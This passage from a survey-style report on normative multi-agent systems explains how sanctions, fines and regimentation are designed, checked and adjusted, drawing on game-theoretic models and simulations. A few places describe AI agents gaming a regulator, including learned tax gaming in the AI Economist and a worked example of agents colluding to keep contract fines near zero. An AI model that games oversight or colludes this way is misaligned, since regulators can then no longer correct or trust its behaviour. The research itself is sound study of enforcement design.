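Enforcers may also be unable to deal with many violations at once. Bench-Capon imagines two machine gunners who are supposed to hold their post, with a sniper behind them who can shoot only one deserter. A gunner who runs alone is certain to die, but if both run, each has a 50 per cent chance of surviving. The penalty for desertion is the same in both cases, yet it deters a gunner only if he expects his comrade to stay. Similarly, if a system can process only a few sanctions at a time, many simultaneous violations can lower p enough to make further violations worthwhile.

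### When a sanction is too heavy

A sanction large enough to deter the most determined violator may be far too large for everyone else. In the traffic illustration, a sanction above 3.2 stops drivers with r = 0 when the collision risk is 20 per cent. But if the norm forbids going forward at all, any sanction above 1.2 makes a driver with r = 0.7 stop even when there is no risk, so the road would be safe but traffic would hardly move.

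Heavy sanctions also discourage permitted actions that enforcers might mistake for violations. If enforcers make this mistake with probability e and impose a sanction s, an agent will take such an action only if its benefit exceeds es. For example, if enforcers misjudge honest product claims 2 per cent of the time, a sanction of 9 deters honest claims worth less than 0.18 to the seller, and a sanction of 200 deters those worth less than 4.

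In Becker's model, the fine should equal the harm the offence does if catching offenders is certain and costs nothing. This avoids overdeterrence, because people then offend only when they gain more than others lose. On the road, the fine for the following driver would be the 0.7 that the car ahead loses in each crash. A driver with r = 0.7 then no longer takes risks of between about 18 and 30 per cent, which leave the pair worse off. If catching offenders is costly, Becker adds that cost to the fine.

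A driver with r = 0 would still go forward at a risk of 20 per cent, because going earns 0.66 after the charge and stopping earns nothing. Becker would accept this because his measure of loss counts the driver's gain, but a designer whose global goal is to prevent collisions would not. Bench-Capon draws a similar distinction between a library fine, which can suit both the reader and the library, and a penalty for risking a train crash, a risk that no payment could make acceptable.

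Even a norm against crashes needs exceptions. In Bench-Capon's example, a train must not enter a tunnel while another is inside, but if the first train gets stuck, the second may have to go in slowly to rescue the passengers. Suppose entering early is normally worth 2 to the driver, a rescue is worth 50, and the probability p of being sanctioned is 50 per cent. Any sanction between 4 and 100 then prevents ordinary violations without preventing the rescue. This works only if the driver cares about the passengers. If the driver doesn't, no sanction for entering will lead to a rescue, and the designer needs a separate norm that requires one.

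## Can a designer compute which norms and sanctions will work?

The deterrence condition gives how large a sanction must be to deter one agent with one temptation. A designer usually has a harder problem, because agents respond to one another and a sanction on one may change what the others do. The designer has a global goal and some idea of what each agent wants. The task is to find norms and sanctions under which agents that pursue their private goals also achieve the global one. Economists call this mechanism design.

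SENSE looks for such norms by simulating agents. Other researchers state the agents' goals in formal logic, so a computer can in principle check a set of norms against everything the agents might do.

### Compliance as a choice in a game

*Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) models a system as a set of states with transitions between them, each belonging to the agent that can make it. A normative system is a set of forbidden transitions that leaves at least one legal transition from every state.

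Each agent has a ranked list of goals, written in a logic for describing possible futures. An agent's utility is the rank of the highest goal that the system guarantees from every starting state. Utilities only order the outcomes for one agent, so they can't be compared between agents.

In the paper's example, two agents want a resource that only one can hold at a time. The holder can keep it or pass it on, and either agent may start with it. Without norms, both agents are at rank 4 on a scale from 0 to 8. Each always has a chance of getting the resource later, but no guarantee.

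Now suppose a norm requires the holder to pass the resource on at every turn. If both agents comply, they alternate and both reach rank 6. If only agent 1 complies, agent 2 can keep the resource for as long as it likes and reaches rank 7, while agent 1 stays at rank 4. The gains over having no norms are:

| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 complies** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
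| **Agent 1 does not comply** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

This is an essential norm, since each agent gains 3 instead of 2 by breaking it while the other complies. For the same reason, it is not what Ågotnes and colleagues call a Nash implementation, a normative system in which full compliance is a Nash equilibrium. It is also the only one of the nine possible normative systems that leaves both agents better off than without norms.

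A Nash implementation may be very unfair. The paper's utilities imply that one such implementation requires agent 1 always to keep the resource and agent 2 always to pass it on. Agent 1 then reaches rank 8 and agent 2 drops to rank 0. Agent 2 still gains nothing by breaking the norm alone, because if agent 1 starts with the resource, agent 2 never receives it.

A program can quickly check whether a given normative system is a Nash implementation by comparing each agent's utility if everyone complies with its utility if it alone does not. Deciding whether any Nash implementation exists is NP-complete, even with two agents, so no known method finds one quickly in every case. A system with 30 transitions has about a billion sets of transitions that the designer might forbid.

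The model has no sanctions, so the search is also limited to norms that agents would follow without them. Each agent decides once, before the system starts, whether to comply with all its norms or none.

### Adding sanctions to the game

Bulling and Dastani include sanctions in their model in *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*. A state in this model is a collection of facts, such as "the car is parked". All agents act at the same time, and their combined actions add or remove facts. A strategy specifies what an agent does in each state, so the agents' strategies together determine the whole course of events.

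Each agent's preferences over these courses of events are a list of statements, each with a number. The statements are in linear temporal logic, which can express claims such as "this is always true" or "this eventually happens". The agent's payoff is the number attached to the first statement on the list that turns out to be true.

The designer then writes two kinds of rules. A counts-as rule marks certain facts, such as parking without paying, as a violation. A sanction rule adds or removes facts when a violation occurs, for example by adding a fine of 50 euros. Agents' preferences can refer to the fine but not to the violation mark, so a norm without a sanction rule leaves every payoff unchanged.

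The designer also states a goal for each combination of preferences the agents might have. The norms and sanctions implement these goals if, for every combination, every Nash equilibrium meets that combination's goal. This is stricter than the test in *Normative System Games*, which only requires full compliance to be one of the equilibria.

### An example with two fines

The following example applies this test to the shared resource, with payoffs chosen for illustration. Agent 1 starts with the resource, and each agent chooses either always to pass it on or always to keep it. The global goal is that both agents get the resource again and again. The norm forbids keeping it for a second turn. Both agents have these preferences:

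| Payoff | Outcome for the agent |
|---|---|
| 4 | never pays a fine and eventually holds the resource for good |
| 3 | never pays a fine and gets the resource again and again |
| 2 | pays a small fine |
| 1 | never pays a fine but eventually loses the resource for good |
| 0 | pays a large fine |

The next table gives the payoffs with and without a sanction, with agent 1's first. Nash equilibria are in bold.

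| Choices | No sanction | Small fine | Large fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 3, 3 | **3, 3** | **3, 3** |
| Agent 1 passes, agent 2 keeps | 1, 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Agent 1 keeps, agent 2 passes | **4, 1** | 2, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Both keep | **4, 1** | **2, 1** | 0, 1 |

Without a sanction, agent 1 keeps the resource whatever agent 2 would do with it, and the norm fails. A small fine makes sharing an equilibrium but leaves a second one in which both agents keep the resource, because agent 1 would rather pay the small fine than hand the resource to an agent that will never return it. Only the large fine passes the test, because it leaves sharing as the only equilibrium.

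In this example, an agent can break the norm and be sanctioned afterwards. The definitions in the 2011 paper instead allow an action only if the state it produces, before any sanction, still exists after the sanction rules have rewritten all the states. In the paper's example, two agents each show heads or tails, and if they show different sides, a sanction rule removes a fact from the resulting state. This makes it impossible for them to show different sides, so the sanction acts as regimentation.

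Norms also pass the test if they leave the agents in a game with no Nash equilibrium, because it is then trivially true that every equilibrium meets the goal. Matching pennies is such a game if each player must settle on heads or tails. One player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so one of them always wants to switch. When norms pass the test this way, the designer can't use the result to predict what the agents will do.

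### How hard the computation is

To check a set of norms and sanctions, a program has to establish that whenever a combination of strategies misses the goal, some agent would gain by switching strategies. Bulling and Dastani prove that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a scale of difficulty that has NP on its first level. Deciding whether any suitable norms and sanctions exist is complete for the third level.

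The levels correspond to nested questions. Solving an NP problem means deciding only whether something exists. The check means deciding whether, for every combination of one kind, something else exists. The search for norms adds another layer, because it means deciding whether there is a set of norms such that, for every bad combination, some agent would gain by switching. As far as anyone knows, both the check and the search would remain hard even for a computer that could answer any NP question instantly.

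The number of strategies grows quickly with the number of states. An agent with two possible actions in each of 10 states has 1,024 strategies, and two such agents have about a million combinations. With 30 states each, they have about a billion billion. Trying every combination is therefore feasible only for small models.

These results describe the worst case, and particular systems may be much easier. *Norm-based mechanism design* (Bulling and Dastani, 2016) again places the problems at the second and third levels and notes that related problems are about as hard. It also provides a language for writing executable environments with norms and sanctions. The 2011 paper leaves open which special cases a computer could solve efficiently.

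A designer could still model a small but important part of a system, such as two agents competing for one resource, and check a few candidate sanctions. A failed check would also be useful if the program returned the equilibrium that misses the goal, which in the example would be the one where both agents keep the resource and agent 1 pays the small fine.

### Choosing a law and choosing how to enforce it

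A designer may already know which norm is needed and only have to decide how to enforce it. In *Enforceable Social Laws*, Boella and van der Torre (2005) separate choosing a law from choosing the control system that enforces it, and point out that the second choice creates its own computational problems. They also consider monitors that cannot observe everything.

Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre (2009), in *Ruling the Blocks World*, likewise take the norms as given and study how to get agents to comply. In their example, a robotic arm should move blocks one at a time, but gets a payoff of 1 for moving a whole stack and 0 for the permitted move. The designer can regiment the norm or attach a fine to the forbidden move. If detection is certain, any fine above 1 is enough.

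By contrast, the rules in Bulling and Dastani's model apply whenever a violation occurs, so the detection probability is always 1. The large fine in the resource example does not depend on certain detection if agents care only about whether they ever pay it. If a monitor has a 10 per cent chance of detecting each violation, an agent that keeps the resource for 50 extra turns has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of avoiding the fine. But an agent that needs the resource for one extra turn has a 90 per cent chance. The designer might therefore need a different control system for the same law, depending on how long agents want to hold the resource.

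### Switching actions off

*Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems* (Perelli, 2019) addresses systems that have no equilibrium, or none that suits the designer. In what Perelli calls normative synthesis, a program generates a norm that regiments agents, rather than sanctioning them, by switching certain actions off and on as the system runs.

Perelli's example is a file-sharing network with two agents. Each decides when to upload its data, which the other downloads one step later, and each wants to keep receiving data. The designer wants to prevent both downloads from happening at once, because this could overload the network. Some equilibria meet this goal, such as the agents taking turns, but others do not, such as both uploading all the time. The solution is a norm that blocks one agent's uploads in odd rounds and the other's in even rounds, so that every equilibrium meets the goal.

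One of these equilibria is useless, however, because neither agent ever uploads anything. Neither can obtain data by changing only its own behaviour, and the network never overloads, so the goal is met. Cars in the SENSE experiments similarly avoided every collision by standing still. A designer who wants the agents to exchange files has to include that in the goal.

Perelli also considers the cost of making actions switchable. If controlling each upload action costs 1, the alternating norm costs 2. Permanently blocking one agent's uploads also prevents simultaneous downloads and costs only 1, so the lowest-cost solution would leave the other agent with no data. In another version of the problem, each blocked action uses energy from a limited supply, so the program also has to plan when to block.

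If the designer can disable any action, they can achieve any goal that some course of events would satisfy, using a norm that leaves each agent only one permitted action at every step. The result is an equilibrium only because no agent has an alternative.

The problem is harder when the designer can control only some actions. Deciding whether a norm can produce an equilibrium that meets the goal is complete for the class 2EXPTIME, so the time needed can grow roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the problem. That is about 4 billion steps for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. Unlike the difficulty of NP-complete problems, this difficulty does not depend on an unproved conjecture. Perelli's method for making every equilibrium meet the goal may take exponentially longer. The paper leaves building a working solver to future research.

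### Searching for good numbers

Designers can avoid these proofs by simulating a system under many settings and keeping the best one. *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021) does this for a simple tax system. It has 200 agents in five wealth groups, and 10 of the agents always try to evade tax. If the authority catches an evader, the evader pays the tax plus a fine. The authority invests the money at a 5 per cent return and distributes it among the agents.

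The program chooses 12 numbers: a tax rate for each group, each group's share of the payout, the detection probability (up to 50 per cent) and the size of the fine. It uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with random candidate sets of numbers, combines the better ones and repeats. It scores each candidate by running 500 simulations of 10 steps each.

Montes and Sierra ran the search once for equality and once for fairness. The equality score is 1 if everyone has the same wealth and approaches −1 as wealth becomes concentrated among a few agents. The fairness score is 1 if all evaders end up in the poorest group and −1 if none do.

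| | Norms chosen for equality | Norms chosen for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 44% | 45% |
| Fine, as a share of the unpaid tax | 61% | 56% |
| Equality score | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Fairness score | −0.28 | 0.93 |

Only about 36 per cent of evaders ended up in the poorest group under the norms chosen for equality, and some became much richer than the average honest agent. The figure was about 97 per cent under the norms chosen for fairness, partly because these norms taxed the two richest groups, where undetected evaders tended to end up, at 72 and 66 per cent. Honest agents in those groups paid the same rates.

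Montes and Sierra also estimated how much each norm contributed to the score by averaging the effect of adding it to different combinations of the others. The fine contributed 0.41 to fairness but only 0.01 to equality. A designer could use such estimates to find sanctions that have little effect on the goal.

However, the fines in this model cannot deter anyone, because evaders never decide whether to pay. If they did, the fairness norms would give them a reason to evade. On a tax bill of 100, an honest agent pays 100. An evader has a 45 per cent chance of paying 156 and otherwise pays nothing, for an average of about 70. Evasion would cost more than paying only if the fine exceeded 122 per cent of the unpaid tax. This calculation leaves out the payouts, which also depend on wealth.

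In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) use an example with regimented norms, which agents cannot break, so that they do not have to model decisions about compliance. They say that designers could extend the method to agents that make such decisions. The search also takes a lot of computation when there are many settings, and a genetic algorithm does not guarantee that its result is the best one or that agents would have no reason to break the norms.

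### When the designer is wrong about the agents

The logical methods assume that agents choose rationally and that the designer knows what they want. A small error about preferences can make a sanction fail. Suppose agent 1 in the resource example would rather pay the large fine than lose the resource for good, swapping its two lowest payoffs. Both agents keeping the resource is then an equilibrium again, even with the fine. If agent 1 would rather pay the fine than share, sharing is no longer an equilibrium.

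Bulling and Dastani's framework allows for some uncertainty, because a designer can list several possible combinations of preferences and require the norms to work for all of them. But if each of 10 agents may have any of three sets of preferences, the list has 59,049 combinations. The designer also has to make sure that the three sets include each agent's actual preferences. In Ye and Steinhardt's experiments, copies of the same language model broke the same norms at different rates after different training, so knowing which model an agent runs on may not be enough to tell the designer what it prefers.

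A Nash equilibrium also requires each agent to expect the right behaviour from the others. With the small fine, agent 1 gets 2 by keeping the resource. If it passes, it gets 3 if agent 2 passes it back and 1 if agent 2 keeps it. If agent 1 cares about its average payoff, it therefore passes only if it thinks agent 2 is more than 50 per cent likely to pass the resource back. With the large fine, passing is better for agent 1 whatever agent 2 does. Whether the large fine works still depends on agent 1's preferences, but not on its beliefs about agent 2.

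A dominant strategy is one that is best whatever the others do. Bulling and Dastani's definitions also cover goals that agents achieve by playing dominant strategies, but the 2011 paper analyses how hard the computation is only for Nash equilibria. It leaves three topics for future work: dominant strategies, agents that break norms as a group, and systems in which only some agents behave rationally.

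*Normative Programs and Normative Mechanism Design* (Bulling and Dastani, 2011) allows for agents that have no access to the norms and so may not know them. The designer would then have to announce a fine before it could deter a first violation.

The model also gives sanctions more power than most real designers have. Bulling and Dastani acknowledge that their sanction rules can change any fact the agents care about, which gives the designer almost complete control over their behavior. They suggest limiting which facts the rules may change and giving some agents preferences that no sanction can affect. A platform that can only charge fees and close accounts could use a model with these limits to check whether those two penalties are enough. If the platform cannot list its agents' likely preferences in advance, it can start with a provisional fee and adjust it as violations occur.

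## How can sanctions be adjusted while the system runs?

A sanction fixed in advance can fail. The designer may have misjudged what agents gain by breaking the norm, or agents that gain more may join later. Conditions can also change so that the norm itself stops helping. A regulator that watches the running system can adjust the sanction, but it needs a rule for when to raise it and when to lower it.

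### Letting the violation rate set the fine

One rule is to raise a fine when many agents break a norm and lower it when few do. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira (2009) tested this in *Adaptive Deterrence Sanctions in a Normative Framework*, using electronic contracts between agents that represent businesses. A contract might oblige one agent to pay and another to deliver, and it may state what an agent owes if it fails. The platform attaches a fine to each obligation, which agents cannot escape, for example because they paid a deposit on joining.

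Every fine starts at zero. After each step of the simulation, a program raises the fine by 0.1 if violations of that obligation exceed a tolerated number, and otherwise lowers it by 0.01. If x of the N agents had to decide whether to meet the obligation, the tolerated number is

0.2N / (1 + e^(−5x/N)) − 0.1N

With 10,000 agents, this allows about 987 violations if all of them face the decision, but 25 if only 100 do. The tolerated share is therefore about 10 per cent in the first case and 25 per cent in the second.

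The program keeps trying to lower fines because a high fine discourages agents from signing contracts at all. The simulated agents differed in how large a fine they would risk and how much they would give up to keep their word. Meeting an obligation cost them 10. If these two traits are independent, the model's formulas imply the following for a contract with one obligation:

| Fine | Agents that refuse to sign | Signers that break the obligation |
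|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 33% | 33% |
| 8.9 | 47% | 10% |
| 10 | 50% | 0% |

Reducing violations to 10 per cent would thus cost the platform almost half of its potential contracts.

The fines stabilized in every reported combination of contract and agent strategy. In one contract, agents that looked ahead broke the first obligation because they expected their partners to break the next one. Once the fines for failing to make amends were high enough, the platform no longer needed fines on the original obligations. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira also reported in *Risk Tolerance and Social Awareness* that fines ended up lower when agents disliked risk or cared more about keeping their commitments.

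These simulations assumed that the platform detects every violation at no cost and that the population stays the same. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira expected the method to adapt quickly to a changing population but did not test this. Given the step sizes, it would probably adapt quickly only when fines need to rise. A fine can climb from 0 to 8.9 in 89 steps but needs 890 to come back down, and it would keep discouraging contracts while it fell.

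### Checking whether the norm helps

Adjusting fines by the violation rate makes sense only if violations harm the system. Dell’Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2020), in *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, do not assume that they do, because full compliance with a badly chosen norm can be useless or harmful. Their supervisor program first learns whether obeying a norm helps the system and then decides whether to encourage compliance.

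In the example, cars circle a two-lane ring road with a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars. The supervisor records whether cars obey each norm. Every 25 steps, it also checks two objectives, which are to keep the average trip short enough and the number of stationary cars low enough. It keeps separate records for each context, meaning light or dense traffic (40 or 80 cars), with or without an obstacle.

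The supervisor fits a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of each variable depends on others, to these records. For each context, the network gives the probability of meeting the objectives when cars obey a norm and when they break it. As an invented example, suppose the system meets its objectives 80 per cent of the time when cars obey the speed limit and 40 per cent when they break it. If cars break it half the time, the overall success rate is 60 per cent. To reach 75 per cent, violations must fall to 12.5 per cent, since 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.75. If the two success rates were reversed, the supervisor would aim for more violations.

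Next, the supervisor has to find a sanction that will produce this change. It uses an estimate of how much each type of driver would pay to break a norm. In the experiments, one type would pay up to 2, another up to 1, and the other two nothing. If the four types are equally common, the share of drivers with a reason to break the norm is at most:

| Sanction | Share with a reason to break the norm |
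|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 0% |

The supervisor would choose a sanction of 3 to reduce violations to 12.5 per cent. Some of its six strategies estimate only the direction of the change. With one of these, it would raise the sanction from 1 to 2, the nearest value expected to bring violations below the current 50 per cent. It then watches the traffic again and repeats the process until the objectives reach the target, starting with the context in which they fail most often.

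The estimate can lead the supervisor to set a higher sanction than it needs. Many drivers who would like to speed, for example, may be stuck behind slower cars. Dell'Anna and colleagues describe a case in which only 30 per cent of agents break a norm that carries no sanction, although more have a reason to. A sanction of 2 would reduce violations, but the supervisor chooses 4, the first value at which its estimated maximum is below 30 per cent.

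The network also learns correlations, which may not reflect causes. For example, cars in a traffic jam obey any speed limit, so obedience could look harmful unless the recorded context accounts for jams.

### How many revisions the supervisor needed

The twelve experiments combined three populations with four pairs of norms. Each pair set a speed limit of 3 or 8 metres per second and a minimum distance of 1 or 2 metres. Each norm could carry a sanction of 0, 1, 2 or 3, which gives 16 combinations per context and 256 configurations across the two contexts. Between 3 and 96 of these configurations met the target, depending on the experiment.

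Dell'Anna and colleagues ran each strategy once from every starting configuration and counted the revisions it needed. The table gives averages for four of the experiments. The random search column was calculated for this report and assumes that the supervisor picks untried configurations at random.

| Configurations that work | Random search | Direction only | Size of change, one norm at a time | Size of change, both norms together |
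|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 256 | 63 | 21 | 52 | 12 |
| 4 of 256 | 50 | 33 | 37 | 8 |
| 6 of 256 | 36 | 6 | 17 | 12 |
| 84 of 256 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

The paper makes random search look worse than it is. It says that a random strategy would explore 98.8 per cent of configurations on average in the hardest experiment, but that figure is the worst case, and the average is about 25 per cent.

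Estimating the change for both norms together was the most reliable strategy, averaging about six revisions across the twelve experiments. When four configurations worked, it never needed more than 13 revisions, while each of the other strategies needed over 100 from some starting points. Treating the norms one at a time did badly because the supervisor calculated each sanction change as if the other norm's violations would stay the same, but then changed both sanctions. When a third of the configurations worked, the learning strategies did little or no better than chance.

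The experiments assume perfect monitoring, correct estimates of drivers' preferences, and preferences that never change. The method therefore handles uncertainty about a norm's effects, but not yet about agents' preferences. If preferences did change, the supervisor's memory could slow its adaptation, because it does not retry a failed configuration until it has tried all the others, even if that configuration would now work.

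### A regulator that learns alongside the players

The regulator can also learn by trial and error while the agents do. *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, which Cheang, José and Sichman presented at the COINE workshop in 2025, describes such a system. It extends the Markov game, in which the players' actions change a shared environment and each player receives rewards along the way. In the norm-enhanced version, the players also see the current norm, and a regulator can change it at regular intervals.

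Five players take turns consuming a shared resource, up to 1,500 units per turn. After each round of five turns, the remaining stock R grows by

0.3R(1 − R/50,000)

The stock grows fastest at 25,000 units, when it adds 3,750 units a round, enough for each of the five players to take 750 a round indefinitely. If all five take the maximum from a stock of 25,000, they exhaust it in the fifth round, after consuming about 34,500 units.

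The regulator sets a consumption limit and a multiplier that scales the fine for exceeding it. It sees the remaining stock and how well regrowth has kept up with consumption. It can change the limit by up to 400 units at a time and the multiplier by up to 0.5, to a maximum of 3. Its reward is the sum of the players' rewards since its last move.

The first experiment varied how often the regulator could act, with 10 runs per setting. When it acted every 50 turns, total consumption reached about 600,000 units per episode of up to 1,000 turns. A steady harvest at the peak growth rate would yield about 750,000. Consumption later fell by about a third, which Cheang and colleagues tentatively attribute to unstable training. Regulators that acted every 200 or 500 turns did worse.

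Faster correction may be only part of the explanation. Greedy players can exhaust the stock in 25 turns, before even the quickest regulator gets a second move, so the norm has to restrain them from the start. A regulator that acts every 500 turns also has only two moves per full episode to learn from, compared with 20 for one that acts every 50 turns.

The second experiment fixed the multiplier at 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 and let the regulator change only the limit. Consumption settled at a higher level with multipliers of 2 and 3. Letting the regulator also choose the multiplier brought no noticeable benefit. This is plausible if a multiplier of 2 is already enough to deter overconsumption, because the necessary fine, unlike the sustainable catch, may not depend on the stock. In that case, a designer could fix a large enough penalty and adjust only the limit.

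The evidence comes from one small game in which all players trained a shared policy, so the regulator had no differences in preferences to discover. Cheang and colleagues do not know whether multipliers above 3 would keep helping.

### Penalties that grow with each violation

A regulator can also adjust the sanction separately for each agent. Under graduated sanctions, a first violation brings a mild penalty and repeated violations bring harsher ones. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom included this among her principles for managing shared resources.

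*Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions* (Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues, 2023) compares three versions of exclusion in a survival game. Ninety agents try to get through 60 levels, each with a stronger enemy than the last. They can fight, defend or cower, and cowering lets an agent recover while others take the risk. After each victory, the group shares out a limited supply of weapons, shields and potions. An agent that breaks the group's agreement on when to fight or defend can lose its share for a number of levels.

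If exclusion is too short, agents that often cower keep receiving weapons they do not use, but if it is too long, so many agents lack equipment that the group can't defeat the enemy. When exclusions had a fixed length, the group got furthest with a length of four levels, and exclusions of seven or more levels were about as bad as none.

In the dynamic version, the group's elected leader could lengthen exclusion by one level for unusually healthy agents and shorten it by one for unusually weak ones. This helped when the initial length was too short, but long exclusions still did harm. In the graduated version, an agent lost one level for its first violation, two for its second and so on, up to a maximum. Results improved as the maximum rose to about five levels, then stayed the same.

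All three versions did equally well at the best length, so the main advantage of graduated exclusion was that the designer did not need to know that length. A high maximum did little harm because few agents reached it. An agent must serve exclusions of one, two, three and four levels, ten in total, before it faces an exclusion of five, and it can collect equipment in between.

Graduated penalties also limit the damage from mistaken punishments. If the leader wrongly punishes a compliant agent 2 per cent of the time over 60 levels, the agent loses about two levels' worth of equipment on average, ignoring overlaps. It would lose almost ten if every exclusion lasted eight levels.

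It is less clear that graduated exclusion deterred anyone. Blackledge and colleagues suggest that it may have encouraged participation, but they measured how far the group got, which better distribution of weapons could also explain.

Some recent proposals apply escalation to AI agents. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests larger penalties, tighter restrictions or longer exclusions when violations are repeated or the evidence is stronger. In *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), a governor program first reduces the rewards of the agents most responsible for a problem. If an agent triggers two penalties within 100 seconds, the program replaces the sanction with regimentation by installing a filter that blocks forbidden actions.

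Escalating penalties deter an agent only if it remembers earlier penalties or its operator responds to them. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain, therefore treats rate limits and suspensions partly as containment, because they restrict the harm that an agent without memory can do even if they do not change its behaviour. Ye and Steinhardt removed offending agents in their experiments and left milder penalties, such as temporary suspension, to future work.

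### When the regulator pursues the wrong measure

An adaptive regulator improves the measure its designer chooses, which may differ from the global goal. In the resource game, the regulator's reward is the players' total, so an equal division counts no more than one in which a single player gets most of the resource. In the ring-road experiments, the target for trip times is 2.5 times what cars would need on an empty road with the norms in force, so a lower speed limit makes the target easier to meet. The supervisor could change only the sanctions, but one that could also choose the limit might meet the target by slowing everyone down.

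*Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (Itkin, 2026) simulated a similar problem in content moderation. A regulator punishes agents whose content is labeled dangerous by a classifier, which can make mistakes. The average usefulness of the content was about 2.21 both with a perfect classifier and with one that wrongly flagged many harmless and productive agents. But a measure that combined enforcement costs with mistakes about the few users who connect separate communities rose from 0.039 to 0.088.

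Itkin also let the regulator adjust how heavily it targeted these connecting users. The regulator failed to target them less when the classifier was unreliable, because its reward depended on raw error rates rather than the combined measure.

A connecting user's position in the network became important when influence could travel through several users. When content influenced only an agent's immediate neighbours, dangerous content from connecting users spread no further than content from anyone else.

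### When agents anticipate the adjustments

Agents may also learn how the regulator reacts and exploit this. *The AI Economist* (2020) describes a simulated economy in which a planner learns to set taxes while workers learn to respond, so each side keeps changing the problem the other faces. In a 2021 paper on the AI Economist, the workers learned to game the taxes, but the planner still achieved better results than the policies it was compared with.

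Introducing the planner later can make such training more stable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the workers first learn under random taxes, so they have experience of many tax rates before the planner begins to learn. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) warns that frequent changes to rewards can destabilise learning. Frequent changes in fines may have the same effect, which would limit the benefit of the quick updates in the resource game.

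Adjusting sanctions can also produce cycles even when no agent is deliberately gaming the system. Itkin cites a 2025 model by Ke and colleagues in which punishment varies with the share of cooperators, and cooperation can keep rising and falling. Relaxing sanctions whenever compliance is high can bring violations back, just as reducing checks can.

Agents could deliberately game the contract fines described earlier. Suppose all agents care only about their own payoffs, act together and face one decision per step. Breaking an obligation saves each of them 10. If they break it once and then comply for ten steps, the fine rises by 0.1 and then falls back to where it started. They can therefore keep the fine near zero and each save about 0.9 per step on average. If the fine fell as fast as it rises, they could break the obligation every second step and each save about 5 per step.

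Lowering fines slowly makes it less profitable for agents to hold back violations until the fine drops, but it also keeps unnecessary fines in place longer when agents become more honest. A single agent among 10,000 has too little influence on the fine to gain by holding back, but an owner who controls thousands of them might.

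## Can agents enforce norms on one another without a central authority?

An authority sets and collects the fines in most of the systems described so far, but some systems have no such authority. In a peer-to-peer network, for example, members send files directly to one another, and the engineers may have left out a central controller for privacy or efficiency. Each member still has a reason to download without uploading. To deter this, the members have to sanction one another, which is called peer punishment.

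Peer punishment creates its own dilemma, the second-order free-riding mentioned earlier. Suppose an agent loses 2 points by punishing a violator, and stopping the violation is worth 1 point to each of 20 agents, including the punisher. The group gains 20 points in total, but the punisher loses 2 and gets back only 1. A group of purely self-interested agents may therefore end up with no enforcement.

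### Axelrod's norms game

Robert Axelrod studied this dilemma in 1986 with a simulation called the norms game, which Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt and tested in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. The game has 20 agents with two traits each. Boldness is an agent's willingness to break the norm, and vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a violation it sees. Each trait has one of eight values (0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1), and the program picks the starting values at random.

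In each round, every agent gets one opportunity to defect. Each opportunity comes with a probability S, between 0 and 1, that any given agent will see the defection. The agent knows S and defects if its boldness is greater. The payoffs are:

| Event | Effect on the agent that acts | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| An agent cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| An agent defects | +3 | −1 for each of the other 19 |
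| An agent punishes a defector | −2 | −9 for the defector |

An agent with a boldness of 3/7, or about 0.43, defects when it gets an opportunity with S = 0.2, because its boldness is greater than S. On average, 3.8 of the other agents see it. If their average vengefulness is 0.5, then 1.9 of them punish it, and its expected payoff is 3 − 1.9 × 9 = −14.1. The other agents lose 1.2 each on average, 1 from the defection and 0.2 from punishing, so the defector falls 12.9 points behind them.

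More generally, if the others have an average vengefulness of V, a defection changes the defector's score relative to theirs by

4 − 169SV

Defecting gives an agent an advantage only if SV is below 4/169, or about 0.024. With V = 0.5, this means S must be below about 5 per cent. If nobody is vengeful (V = 0), defecting always gives an advantage.

An agent's score relative to the others determines whether it reproduces. Each generation lasts four rounds. At the end, agents whose total score is at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies of themselves, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. In the rebuilt version, the program then adds or removes agents at random to return the population to 20. It stores each trait as three binary digits, and each digit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping when an agent reproduces, which creates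 new combinations of traits.

### Why the norm collapses

Average vengefulness starts at about 0.5, so bold agents do badly and boldness falls. Vengefulness then falls too, because an agent that punishes a defector loses 2 points, while the average score of the other 19 agents drops by only 9/19, or about 0.5. An agent that doesn't punish keeps its 2 points and benefits just as much from the deterrence that others provide.

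Eventually few agents are bold, so defections are rare, but few agents are vengeful enough to punish one. When a mutation produces a bold agent, it defects without punishment, outscores the others and multiplies.

Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations. Two runs ended with high boldness and almost no vengefulness, two with little of either, and only one with the norm in place. He concluded that the norm would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations, nearly all of which ended in collapse. They also showed mathematically that in the only evolutionarily stable state, every agent is fully bold and never punishes.

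In that state, each agent gains 3 points a round from its own defection and loses 19 from the other agents' defections, for a total of −16. If nobody defected, each would get 0. But a single vengeful agent cannot reverse this. It would see about half of the other 19 agents' defections each round and lose 19 points by punishing them, while each defector would lose only 4.5 points on average.

### Punishing agents that do not punish

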